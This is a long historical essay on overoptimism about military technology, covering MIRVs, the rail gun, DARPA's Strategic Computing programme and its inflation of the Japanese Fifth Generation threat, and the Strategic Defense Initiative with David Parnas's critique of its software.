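The physicist Herbert York coined the phrase "fallacy of the last move" in 1969. Lin thinks the fallacy appeals to officials who want closure, because once they consider a weapon decisive, they can move on to other problems. Officials can make this mistake even after being warned, as they did with MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads.

The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. They were a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles, and they could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. In 1971 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, called them the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited each side's missiles but not the warheads on each missile. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles to America's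 1,054, yet the White House counted about 5,900 American warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones.

A month later Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators he was confident that this lead would last the agreement's five years, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs of their own. The Soviets began deploying them in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016).

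Kissinger's forecast was defensible, because at that rate the Soviets could not close a gap of about 2,200 warheads before the agreement expired in 1977. But American policymakers more broadly had an inflated expectation that the Soviets would not match the technology for a generation. In 1969 the US arms control agency had already predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. With 400 missiles, it could then deliver 3,200 warheads, about three for every American land-based missile. The CIA detected the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme the same year. Gerard Smith, the director of the arms control agency, wanted to offer Moscow a MIRV ban, but Nixon forbade it. Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger longed to regain nuclear superiority, which gave them a motive to believe that the lead would last.

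MIRVs made both countries less secure by making a first strike more rewarding. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* explains that an attacker would probably want two warheads for each target, to allow for malfunctions and misses. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 can cover only 500 silos, which leaves the attacker with no silo missiles and the victim with at least 500. If every missile carries eight warheads, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 250 missiles and keep 750. In general, when two equal forces carry *m* warheads per missile, an attacker must fire 2/*m* of its missiles to cover all of the enemy's.

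Each side could do this calculation for the other. In a crisis, a government that waited might lose its land-based missiles, so both sides had a reason to fire early. A strike on silos would not destroy the missiles on submarines, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation, but the pressure to act quickly was still dangerous.

The United States may still have been right to pursue MIRVs. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban, and Pentagon planners doubted that they could reliably monitor Soviet missile defences. An official could reasonably have supported MIRVs on those grounds while expecting the Soviets to match them within a few years. But that expectation would also have given the official more reason to bargain over MIRVs in 1969, before either side had finished its tests.

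### When optimism pays

Lin accepts that no one would build anything new if everyone dismissed untested technology. In the 1970s, people doubted that the satellite navigation system GPS was technically feasible, and in 1977 congressional auditors objected that its intended users had not formally established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. But today nearly every mobile American military platform relies on GPS.

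The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that moderate overconfidence is an advantage in war and international politics because it helps people seize opportunities and persevere after setbacks, but that too much leads to miscalculation and unnecessary conflict. Lin extends the argument to technology and cites two studies of chief executives. One found that overconfident executives were better at exploiting opportunities for innovation, while the other found that they overestimated the returns on their projects and distorted their companies' investment. Lin credits the second study's researchers with the idea of a "sweet spot" that reconciles the findings, where confidence is high enough to drive action but still responds to feedback.

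The idea of a sweet spot for optimism explains nothing if people locate it only after seeing the results, calling the optimists behind successes confident and those behind failures reckless. It is more useful when applied to the size of each commitment. Suppose a weapon would cost 100 units, be worth 300 if it worked and, based on the evidence, have a 20 percent chance of working. Paying for everything at once brings an expected loss of 40 units (0.2 × 300 − 100). But if a first stage costing 10 of the 100 units reveals whether the weapon will work, and officials stop when it will not, the expected gain is 32 units (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 10). Overconfidence that persuades officials to pay for the first stage does no harm here unless they then ignore the result.

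The rail gun's first fifteen years look like a long first stage. The Navy spent about $500 million learning what made the gun impractical, including its slow rate of fire, and stopped without ever testing it at sea. Future Combat Systems cost almost forty times as much in less than a decade, though the rail gun's advocates may have exaggerated just as much.

A rail gun may yet prove practical. TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* reports that Japan has fired one from a ship at a target vessel, and that the US Navy fired its old prototype on land again in February 2025, perhaps only for hypersonics research. But designing a battleship around the gun is a much larger bet than developing it. Construction of the first ship is not due to begin until the early 2030s, which leaves time to test the gun at sea. Congress may also end the project before then.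 *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that opposition from both parties was growing even before the November 2026 elections.

Excessive optimism is clearest when a forecast does not change after disappointing results. GAO found that several major programmes had delayed important interim milestones or failed to set new delivery dates, and it questioned programmes that kept their delivery dates fixed. A manager can remain confident in a late weapon and continue working on it while still announcing a later date. Estimates from people who gain nothing from a programme's approval provide another check, particularly if they prove more accurate over many programmes.

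Researchers should test Johnson's argument directly before officials rely on it when buying weapons. They could record how confident managers are at the start, compare programmes with equally mature technology, and measure what each delivered for its money. They would have to include cancelled programmes, because leaving them out would make overconfidence look less harmful than it is.

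## How fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project funded American military AI

Advocates of the rail gun and Future Combat Systems exaggerated their own technology, but officials can also win money by exaggerating a rival's. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, persuaded Congress to pay for a large AI programme called Strategic Computing, partly by pointing to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The historians Roland and Shiman found in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that DARPA's leaders privately thought Japan was far behind. DARPA commissioned their history, which gave them unusual access to the people involved, but withdrew its support before publication.

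### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. Engineers classified earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips. Most of those machines carried out one instruction at a time, but MITI wanted a computer with many processors that would work simultaneously to draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

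The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules rather than the steps of a calculation, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the rule that every tanker carries fuel and the fact that a certain ship is a tanker, the computer can infer that the ship carries fuel. The project aimed to build a "parallel inference machine" with about 1,000 processors, making between 100 million and 1 billion such inferences a second. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays these details from Koichi Furukawa, a project participant. MITI allowed ten years: three for the basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype.

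Work began in 1982 at the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). According to Furukawa, the planners wanted Japan to move from catching up with foreign industry to making original contributions to science, and they accepted the risks. MITI invited foreign research institutes to take part and presented interim results at international symposiums, which made the project easy for foreigners to assess.

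The project eventually ran for eleven years and cost about ¥54 billion. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) converts this to about $417 million and reports a staff of around 100 young engineers.

### A warning and a sceptical review

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published the book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge-processing computers would dominate the industry by the 1990s, and that America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These systems were beginning to make money. By the middle of the decade Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that one of them, which helped configure its computers for customers, was saving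 it $40 million a year.

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, was less alarmed. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he described visiting ICOT, then staffed by about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on three-year loans from Japanese companies. He thought they would probably succeed in building parallel logic machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. But the larger goals included common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as that a parked lorry may drive away. McCarthy asked who at ICOT was working on it and was told "no-one". He argued that common sense required fundamental discoveries, which nobody could schedule, and that engineers on loan from computer companies were probably the wrong people to make them.

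Both men had something at stake. Common sense was McCarthy's own field, and he wanted governments to fund researchers' own proposals instead of a single national plan. Feigenbaum had co-founded an expert-systems company, Teknowledge, and held shares in another, later called IntelliCorp. Both companies later won Strategic Computing contracts. These interests don't settle who was right about Japan, but any visitor could check McCarthy's main piece of evidence.

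Japan deserved to be taken seriously because it had taken the lead in making cars and, within a decade, had overtaken the United States in memory chips. But these were manufacturing successes, and according to Roland and Shiman, the United States was still ahead in virtually every important aspect of computer research and development in 1981. Japan's record with chips was therefore good evidence that it could build the Fifth Generation's hardware, but much weaker evidence that it would discover how to make a machine reason like a person.

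### Kahn's draft and Cooper's demands

The idea for an American programme came from Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's computing office since 1979. DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Kahn had wanted more money for basic research before Japan announced its project. The federal share of national spending on computer research had fallen from about two-thirds in the 1950s to 15 percent. He also believed that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. Roland and Shiman count the Japanese announcement as a further influence on him, so he did not cite Japan merely to sell the programme.

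In September 1982 Kahn drafted a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. He proposed to fund the three fields on their merits and expected only one or two specific military applications to get far in that time. He justified the programme by citing competition with Japan, which he wrote planned to spend five times as much as the United States on broadly useful AI technology. He called AI the "last bastion" of American leadership in computing.

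Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the idea but thought he couldn't sell it in that form. He had sounded out influential members of Congress and their aides, who were receptive but advised him to return with a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper wanted military products with delivery dates. Kahn replied that nobody could have asked the explorers Lewis and Clark, before they set out, to describe what they would find. Without dates or products, Congress could not have distinguished slow progress from failure, but any date for a discovery would have been a guess.

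Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, was a compromise. It included three military applications, but they would receive less than a fifth of the first phase's $689 million. It also replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat, but kept the same three main fields of research.

Cooper was still dissatisfied with the plan, so while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite it. Kahn had expected better chips to lead to better computers, then better AI, and eventually new military systems. Conway reversed the order, so that the military systems would determine what AI, computers and chips the researchers had to produce. Kahn found the result "inflammatory". He agreed to collect experts' forecasts for its timetable, but only if the document named no author.

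DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, issued on 28 October 1983, proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence technology". The army would get a vehicle that could drive itself, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. The executive summary bases its case on military need and economic strength and does not mention Japan.

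The military need for machines that could adapt by themselves was real. DARPA described a recent conflict in which four aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar together and then flew off in four directions. The radar tracked the centre of the group and lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but programmers at home took several days to write new software and get it to the field. However, the need for an adaptive machine was no evidence that anyone could build one within ten years.

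### How far the targets exceeded existing systems

The plan's technical sections gave figures that readers could compare with the systems of the day. An expert system "fires" a rule each time it applies one.

| Requirement | Existing systems in 1983 | Target | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the vehicle's expert system | about 2,000 | about 6,500 | about 3 times |
| Rules fired per second in the vehicle | 50–100 | 7,000 | 70–140 times |
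| Instructions per second for the vehicle's vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion | 250–3,300 times |
| Rules in the navy's expert system | about 2,000 | about 20,000 | about 10 times |

The increases in speed were arguably the more realistic part of the plan, although they look the most extravagant. Furukawa reported that the speed of a single processor in Japan's inference machines quadrupled every three years. At that rate, a 70- to 140-fold increase would take nine to eleven years, close to DARPA's ten-year timetable. The vision targets would take twelve to eighteen years, so DARPA also needed many processors working in parallel. It had to fit them into a box of less than half a cubic metre that drew under a kilowatt.

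The seemingly modest increase in the number of rules was harder to achieve because faster computers did not remove the need for programmers to interview specialists and turn their knowledge into rules one at a time. In the early 1970s, MYCIN, a medical expert system, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that pace, the vehicle's 6,500 rules would take about 270 person-years, and the navy's 20,000 rules would take more than 800. Programmers had better methods by 1983, but DARPA still needed them to write rules much faster, and it hoped that tools designed to work for any subject would make this possible.

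Even a system with enough rules, running fast enough, might fail in a situation its programmers had not foreseen. McCarthy's doubts about common sense therefore applied to the American programme as much as to the Japanese one. In an earlier version of the plan, DARPA had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". The final plan nevertheless included a detailed timetable up to 1993.

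Some managers then made the schedule harder. Clinton Kelly, who ran the autonomous vehicle project, and a colleague asked experienced computer vision researchers what would be reasonable. Kelly found their answers too cautious and later recalled that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and Kelly settled for an easier schedule that they still thought too difficult. A loose promise thus became an obligation for the contractors, as in the promise-requirement cycle.

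### A different pitch for each audience

Cooper, Kahn and Conway varied their argument by audience. To computer scientists, they spoke first about money for equipment and basic research, then about Japan, and last about military uses. The money did not come out of existing grants. Many scientists doubted DARPA's claims but saw little reason to oppose the programme. At a conference in 1985, one participant called it a success already, because "We've got the money."

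DARPA's leaders stressed the programme's applications to the armed services, since an admiral or general was unlikely to be moved by a new type of processor. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility protested that DARPA was designing "killer robots". Roland and Shiman say this opposition made the programme more credible in the Pentagon, where officers wanted the machines the group opposed.

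Japan was the most effective argument with Congress. Feigenbaum had testified there that the age of reasoning machines was inevitable. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more. Cooper was therefore taking advantage of alarm that already existed in Congress.

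Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan to judge the project for themselves. They and others who made the trip concluded that Japan was far behind the United States in computing and AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate languages. Yet he later said of the campaign in Congress, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He told Roland and Shiman that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members, and had even gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. President Reagan signed the bill funding the programme on 8 December 1983.

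Cooper's statement that he did not believe in the danger he described is unusually good evidence of deliberate threat inflation, because historians rarely have such an admission from an official. But he made it after the Fifth Generation had disappointed its admirers, when he had a reason to remember having doubted it. Other people's fear was plainly sincere. Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, was worried about Japan. So was Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory and wrote to the heads of computer companies to warn them.

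The budgets also suggest the fear was excessive. MITI's first three-year stage cost about ¥8 billion, or roughly $62 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three budget years of Strategic Computing. Kahn had warned that Japan would outspend the United States five to one on AI, but DARPA's plan came to almost five times the Japanese budget. The comparison is rough, because DARPA's figure includes work on chips and MITI's excludes Japanese companies' own spending. Over the life of the two programmes, the United States spent an extra $1 billion, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project it was supposedly responding to.

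Members of Congress could have learned most of this by asking, but the people best placed to correct their view of Japan benefited from it.

### Two dissenters on the Pentagon's panel

DeLauer asked the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to study the military uses of the new computers. The study was not fully independent. Cooper paid for it from DARPA's budget, it was partly meant to win support within the Pentagon, and its executive secretary, Ronald Ohlander, managed AI research for DARPA. The panel endorsed the programme in December 1984, but two of its members disagreed with important parts of the plan.

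Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett both knew from experience how large computer projects go wrong. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360, one of the most important computers of the 1960s, and had written a famous book about what he learned. Everett had worked on America's computerised air defence system and was now president of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering organisation. They doubted that AI was as ready for use as DARPA believed, and they had reservations about the chosen applications.

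Everett thought the services needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Brooks wrote that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He feared it would waste the efforts of a generation of young scientists on problems nobody was ready to solve. He proposed instead that the military use powerful small computers, which commercial competition was already improving.

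Their objections changed nothing, mainly because they came too late. Congress had approved the money a year earlier, and DARPA had already awarded 39 research contracts. The dissent also appeared deep inside a favourable report, where a busy official could easily miss it. Neither man tried to stop the programme or had the power to reshape it. Their advice would have been more useful to the Pentagon in the summer of 1983, when DARPA was still choosing its applications and could have dropped one without breaking a contract.

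### What the Japanese project delivered

ICOT's engineers built parallel inference machines, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. They started with an existing language, Prolog, but created their own after finding that Prolog was not designed for many processors working at once. The top of the original target range, 1 billion inferences a second, was still a forecast for future machines in 1993.

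The software was also hard for anyone else to use because most of the large programs ran properly only on ICOT's special computers. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary ones. McCarthy had been right to think that the engineers could build the hardware but to doubt that they could build machines with human-like understanding.

Treleaven (1992), a computer scientist at University College London, called the project a major success in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He accepted that the planners had been too optimistic about speech processing, but argued that they had no real alternative to logic programming at the time. He also praised the project's influence on Japanese software research and on how other governments organised joint research. The project could succeed in these ways without becoming the threat that Feigenbaum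 and McCorduck described.

### What Strategic Computing delivered

Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised, but its parts fared very differently.

Expert systems were the greatest disappointment. DARPA hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose tools that other contractors could fill with rules on any subject. Teknowledge delivered late and fell short of its specifications. IntelliCorp added useful features to its existing product but never combined all the features it had promised in one tool. Contractors went back to writing a separate expert system for each task. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation of expert systems had been narrow and brittle.

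Computer vision also fell well short of the plan, which called for an autonomous vehicle to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered about a kilometre of paved road at 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. This was a real gain, but the vehicle was not yet reliable. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road caused errors, and its performance varied from one day to the next. Before a later demonstration, engineers ran over 400 tests in two months.

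The frequent demonstrations made this worse. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, could not risk a public failure, so it chose cautious methods that would work on its own test track. University researchers who wanted to try riskier ideas could rarely get time on the vehicle. By 1987 planners had dropped the goal of a vehicle that could carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993. Cooper had wanted dated milestones to hold researchers accountable, but here they encouraged engineers to design for the demonstrations rather than for combat conditions.

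The pilot's assistant came closer to success. The Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, describes a simulated flight in March 1988 in which Lockheed's version found a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. The software took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but this did not worry the developers, who had expected to start with slow machines and move to faster ones. The air force was pleased enough to continue, but by about 1991 it was clear that the project would not be finished.

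Speech recognition and the understanding of written English did better than DARPA had planned. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon University system could recognise 1,000 spoken words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. By the end of the programme, systems could handle 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. DARPA had abandoned speech recognition in 1976 because progress seemed too slow, underestimating a field that later produced one of the programme's best results.

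### How the AI boom ended

The AI boom of the early 1980s was largely commercial. Companies rushed to buy expert systems, and new firms hired students out of graduate school to build them. In the later 1980s investors lost patience with firms that took too long to deliver. New general-purpose workstations also took over the market for the specialised computers that many AI programs ran on, much as Brooks had expected small commercial machines to do.

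Government funding also tightened when a 1985 deficit-reduction law largely ended the Reagan defence build-up and disrupted Strategic Computing. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He had argued that AI had not found any general principles and that successful expert systems were merely clever programs for narrow tasks. On his first trip to the West Coast, he called in the contractors one by one and gave each fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp learned they could expect no new money for their general-purpose tools.

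Schwartz was largely right about expert systems, but the field depended so heavily on DARPA that one sceptical director could do it considerable harm. Ciocca and colleagues later feared a similar backlash against military AI. Strategic Computing was only one cause of the decline, which Roland and Shiman trace to the wider computing community, especially commercial AI. DARPA's promises probably made the decline worse by giving officials an ambitious standard that the technology failed to meet.

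DARPA kept funding computers, but its goal changed. As early as 1987, Stephen Squires, who managed the agency's work on parallel machines, drafted a plan to turn the programme towards scientific calculation. By the early 1990s, DARPA had replaced machine intelligence with "high performance computing" as its goal.

### Whether the money was well spent

The best case for Strategic Computing is its work on parallel computers. Before the programme, designers were running into physical limits on the speed of a single processor. DARPA paid for several competing designs that divided the work among many processors, and together they showed the approach could solve real problems. John Hennessy, a leading computer designer at Stanford, credited Squires with showing the field how to get past those limits. Intel worked with Carnegie Mellon to make a smaller version of one DARPA-funded machine. The programme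 also trained graduate students and gave researchers equipment they could not otherwise have afforded.

There is also evidence against this view. Thinking Machines, the best-known company that DARPA supported, sold about 125 of its parallel computers, but only about a tenth went to commercial customers. Many of the computers apparently sat idle because they were so hard to program, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. Companies competing over personal computers, which most computer professionals, including those around DARPA, had looked down on, spent far more on research than DARPA's $1 billion. Some of the progress that DARPA's supporters credit to the programme would therefore have happened anyway, though it is hard to say how much.

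Even if the money was well spent, Congress had approved it partly on the false premise that Japan was about to dominate AI. A legislator who rejected that premise could still reasonably have supported better chips, parallel computers and speech recognition, but might have funded the work more slowly and asked for fewer public demonstrations.

### What one case can prove

The episode shows that officials can win money by invoking a threat they themselves discount, and that a public correction may not stop them. Congress approved the programme in the same year that McCarthy reported what he had found at ICOT.

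This episode does not establish that fear of Japan was necessary to win the funding. The Reagan administration was already expanding the defence budget rapidly, and DARPA had an excellent reputation in Congress. Legislators were also worried about Japanese chips and cars, independently of ICOT's work. In one draft, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union, which suggests that another threat might have worked almost as well. To measure how much the Japanese argument added, a researcher would have to compare many proposals of similar quality, some of which cited a foreign rival and some of which did not.

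We also can't tell from one case how often such warnings are wrong. Historians are more likely to investigate how officials promoted a threat if it turned out to be exaggerated. When a warning proves correct, people tend to remember it as foresight, even if the officials who gave it exaggerated in the same way. An agency that dismissed every report of foreign progress would sometimes be badly surprised.

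Congress could have tested DARPA's case by asking how much money the agency would want if Japan cancelled its project. Kahn's original reasons, the decline in federal support and the promise of the three technologies, would still have applied, but Cooper would have had to defend the cost and timetable on those grounds alone.

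## How the Strategic Defense Initiative treated a goal as a coming capability

On 23 March 1983, while DARPA was still drafting Strategic Computing, President Reagan used a televised speech to ask American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted the United States to be able to destroy Soviet ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars".

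Reagan presented this as a goal and warned that scientists might not achieve it before the end of the century. He claimed only that technology had advanced far enough to make it reasonable to begin, which was a defensible case for research. Other officials soon made the stronger claim that the United States could build such a defence.

### What the defence would have to do

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. A layered defence would attack missiles in each phase of that flight, so that later weapons could hit any missiles the earlier ones missed.

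| Phase | Rough duration | Advantage for the defender | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the rocket engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and one hit destroys every warhead on the missile | The defender needs weapons close to the launch site, probably in orbit |
| Midcourse, as released warheads and decoys coast through space | About 20 minutes | This phase leaves the most time to act | Without air resistance, light decoys travel just like heavy warheads |
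| Terminal, as the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | About a minute | Air slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads | There is almost no time for another attempt |

Computers would have to connect all this. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) lists their tasks, which included calculating each missile's path, telling warheads from decoys, assigning targets to weapons and checking whether each shot had worked. A Pentagon study team reportedly planned for an attack by 2,000 missiles, each releasing 10 to 100 objects or more. If all the missiles survived the boost phase, the computers would have had to track 20,000 to 200,000 objects or more.

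In theory, several layers of defense can stop far more warheads than one. Suppose the Soviet Union launches 10,000 warheads and each of three layers stops 90 percent of those that reach it. Then 1,000 warheads get past the first layer, 100 past the second and 10 past the third. If each layer stops 70 percent, 270 get past all three.

This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, but they would share sensors, communications and software. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that an error disables the whole network. The expected number of warheads getting through then rises from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,009. Almost all of that total comes from the shared failure, so a fourth layer on the same network would barely reduce it.

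### From desirable to feasible

Four days after Reagan's speech, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said on television that the aim was a "thoroughly reliable and total" defence. He saw no reason why it could not be done. James Abrahamson, the air force general who became the first director of the SDI office in 1984, said that America could "produce miracles".

Neither remark was evidence about lasers, sensors or software. Weinberger took the lack of known obstacles as a sign that the defence was feasible, although engineers had hardly begun to look for them. Abrahamson relied on the country's general record of solving hard problems, but its record on missile defence was worse. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the Army's research director, Richard Morse, testified in 1961 that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, an earlier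 missile defence. The Army never deployed Nike Zeus to protect the country.

Some senior officials were less confident. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, privately opposed SDI while promoting Strategic Computing to Congress. Keeping such doubts private makes expert support for a program look stronger to legislators.

Officials also used two standards of success. Abrahamson conceded in 1984 that a perfect defence was unrealistic, and by 1987 his office was planning a first phase that would strengthen deterrence by stopping only part of an attack. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review of the programme's first decade, describes the original mission as helping to deter a massive Soviet attack. A partial defence might do that, because Soviet planners could no longer be sure of destroying a particular target. But it could not make nuclear weapons obsolete, since even 1 percent of 10,000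 warheads getting through would mean 100 nuclear explosions. A supporter could answer technical critics by defending the goal of deterrence and still offer the public a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

### How far beam weapons fell short

Much of the early excitement concerned directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a laser could in principle hit a missile during the few minutes when its engines were firing. But the beam would have to stay focused on one spot, across perhaps thousands of kilometres, until it had damaged the missile.

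The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published a study of these weapons in 1987. Its panel included scientists from weapons laboratories and had access to classified work. The panel estimated that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power output and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Chemical lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts but needed at least 100 times more power. Excimer lasers, which would fire from the ground and reflect off mirrors in space, needed about 10,000 times more energy per pulse. Particle accelerators needed about a hundredfold increase in both voltage and the share of time they could operate.

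If performance doubled every two years, a hundredfold improvement would take about 13 years and a 10,000-fold improvement about 27. Computer chips were improving at roughly that pace, but lasers had no comparable record. A more powerful laser also produces more waste heat, which can spoil its beam. The panel thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn enough to decide whether such weapons could work.

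The SDI office called these conclusions unduly pessimistic and still expected to decide in the 1990s whether to begin full-scale development. Later events supported the physicists' conclusions. By 1993 Congress had directed the Pentagon to move technologies 10 to 15 years from use, including directed energy, out of the SDI office. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a separate review of these weapons, the office requested only $103 million for all its directed-energy work in the 1994 budget year.

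The research received less money than planned, as supporters could fairly point out, but a shortfall of about a quarter can hardly explain why performance remained far below what a weapon required. The space-based chemical laser got $873 million of a planned $1,121 million, or 78 percent, and the main ground-based lasers got 72 percent.

A later attempt to put a laser on a modified Boeing 747 also failed to produce a usable weapon. The Pentagon mothballed the aircraft in 2011. Robert Gates, the former defence secretary, said the concept required a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that in 2026 the United States still had no directed-energy weapon in full operational service.

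### Why Parnas would not trust the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a $1,000-a-day advisory panel on battle-management computing (Parnas, 1988, *SDI*). He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could build trustworthy software for SDI. He said he had no general objection to weapons research.

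His argument begins with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold 15, because small changes in the load produce small changes in the structure. A program can behave correctly for two inputs and fail for one between them, because a single different digit may make it run different instructions. Large programs have far too many possible states for engineers to test every one.

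Software is still useful because programmers find and correct errors through long testing and actual use. Parnas thought this would be impossible for SDI. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of battle. The attack would destroy some of the computers and sensors, and nobody could predict which. Engineers could not realistically rehearse a nuclear war, and a real one would be over before they could repair anything. He concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could have good reason to believe beforehand that it would.

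Parnas expected better methods to help, but not enough. In 1977 he began rewriting a navy aircraft program to demonstrate the best academic techniques. The navy expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors without eliminating them. They also worked best when programmers had built similar systems before, and nobody had built anything similar to SDI's battle-management system.

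Mathematical proof was another possibility, since a proof can cover every input instead of a sample. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. *Star Wars*, a discussion of computer scientists' professional duties, quotes a 1985 magazine estimate that SDI would need up to 100 million lines of error-free code, or 200,000 times as many. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, but that does not answer Parnas's other objection. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a complete specification for recognising decoys that the Soviets had not yet designed.

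Parnas was equally doubtful about AI. He found the specialists' rules in expert systems inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers added a rule whenever a system failed, which made its behaviour harder to predict. Parnas also doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, so SDI might have no specialists to consult for that task. A program that learned from examples would not need a specialist's rules, but it would need examples resembling the decoys the enemy would use.

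### The panel's reply

The remaining panel members, who became known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 and agreed with part of the criticism. Contractors had chosen their sensors and weapons first and treated software as something to add afterwards, and the group thought the resulting designs depended far too much on central coordination.

The group proposed a decentralised defence instead. Each battle station, a satellite or ground site with its own weapons, would work largely by itself and exchange only limited information with the others. If one station failed, the rest could continue, and engineers could test a few stations and infer how the full system would behave. Some stations would waste shots on the same target, but the group considered this a reasonable trade-off for simpler software. It concluded that engineers could develop the necessary computers and software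 within several years.

This was a serious answer to the problem of size. In the earlier calculation, the shared network causes almost all the expected damage, so making the stations independent would help more than adding another layer. But the stations would not be fully independent if they all ran the same program, because an unforeseen decoy could fool them all at once.

Parnas also objected that each station would need data from other satellites to track objects accurately and distinguish warheads from decoys. Each station would have to perform most of the functions of the whole defence, so its software would still be large. The stations could interfere with one another even without exchanging messages, for instance if one station's weapon disturbed another's sensor. Tests of a single station would therefore be a poor guide to how hundreds would behave in a nuclear battle.

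Supporters also pointed to the American telephone network, a huge distributed computer system that worked reliably. But the network handled real calls every day, so engineers could find and correct its faults. It also did not have to work for the first time while an enemy was destroying parts of it.

### A public argument about competence and motive

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had also protested against Strategic Computing, helped bring the dispute to a wider audience. In October 1985 it and MIT jointly organised a debate. Parnas and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum opposed Danny Cohen, who chaired the SDI panel, and Charles Seitz, another panel member. Bowyer (2002) used the debate to teach computing students about software whose failure can kill people.

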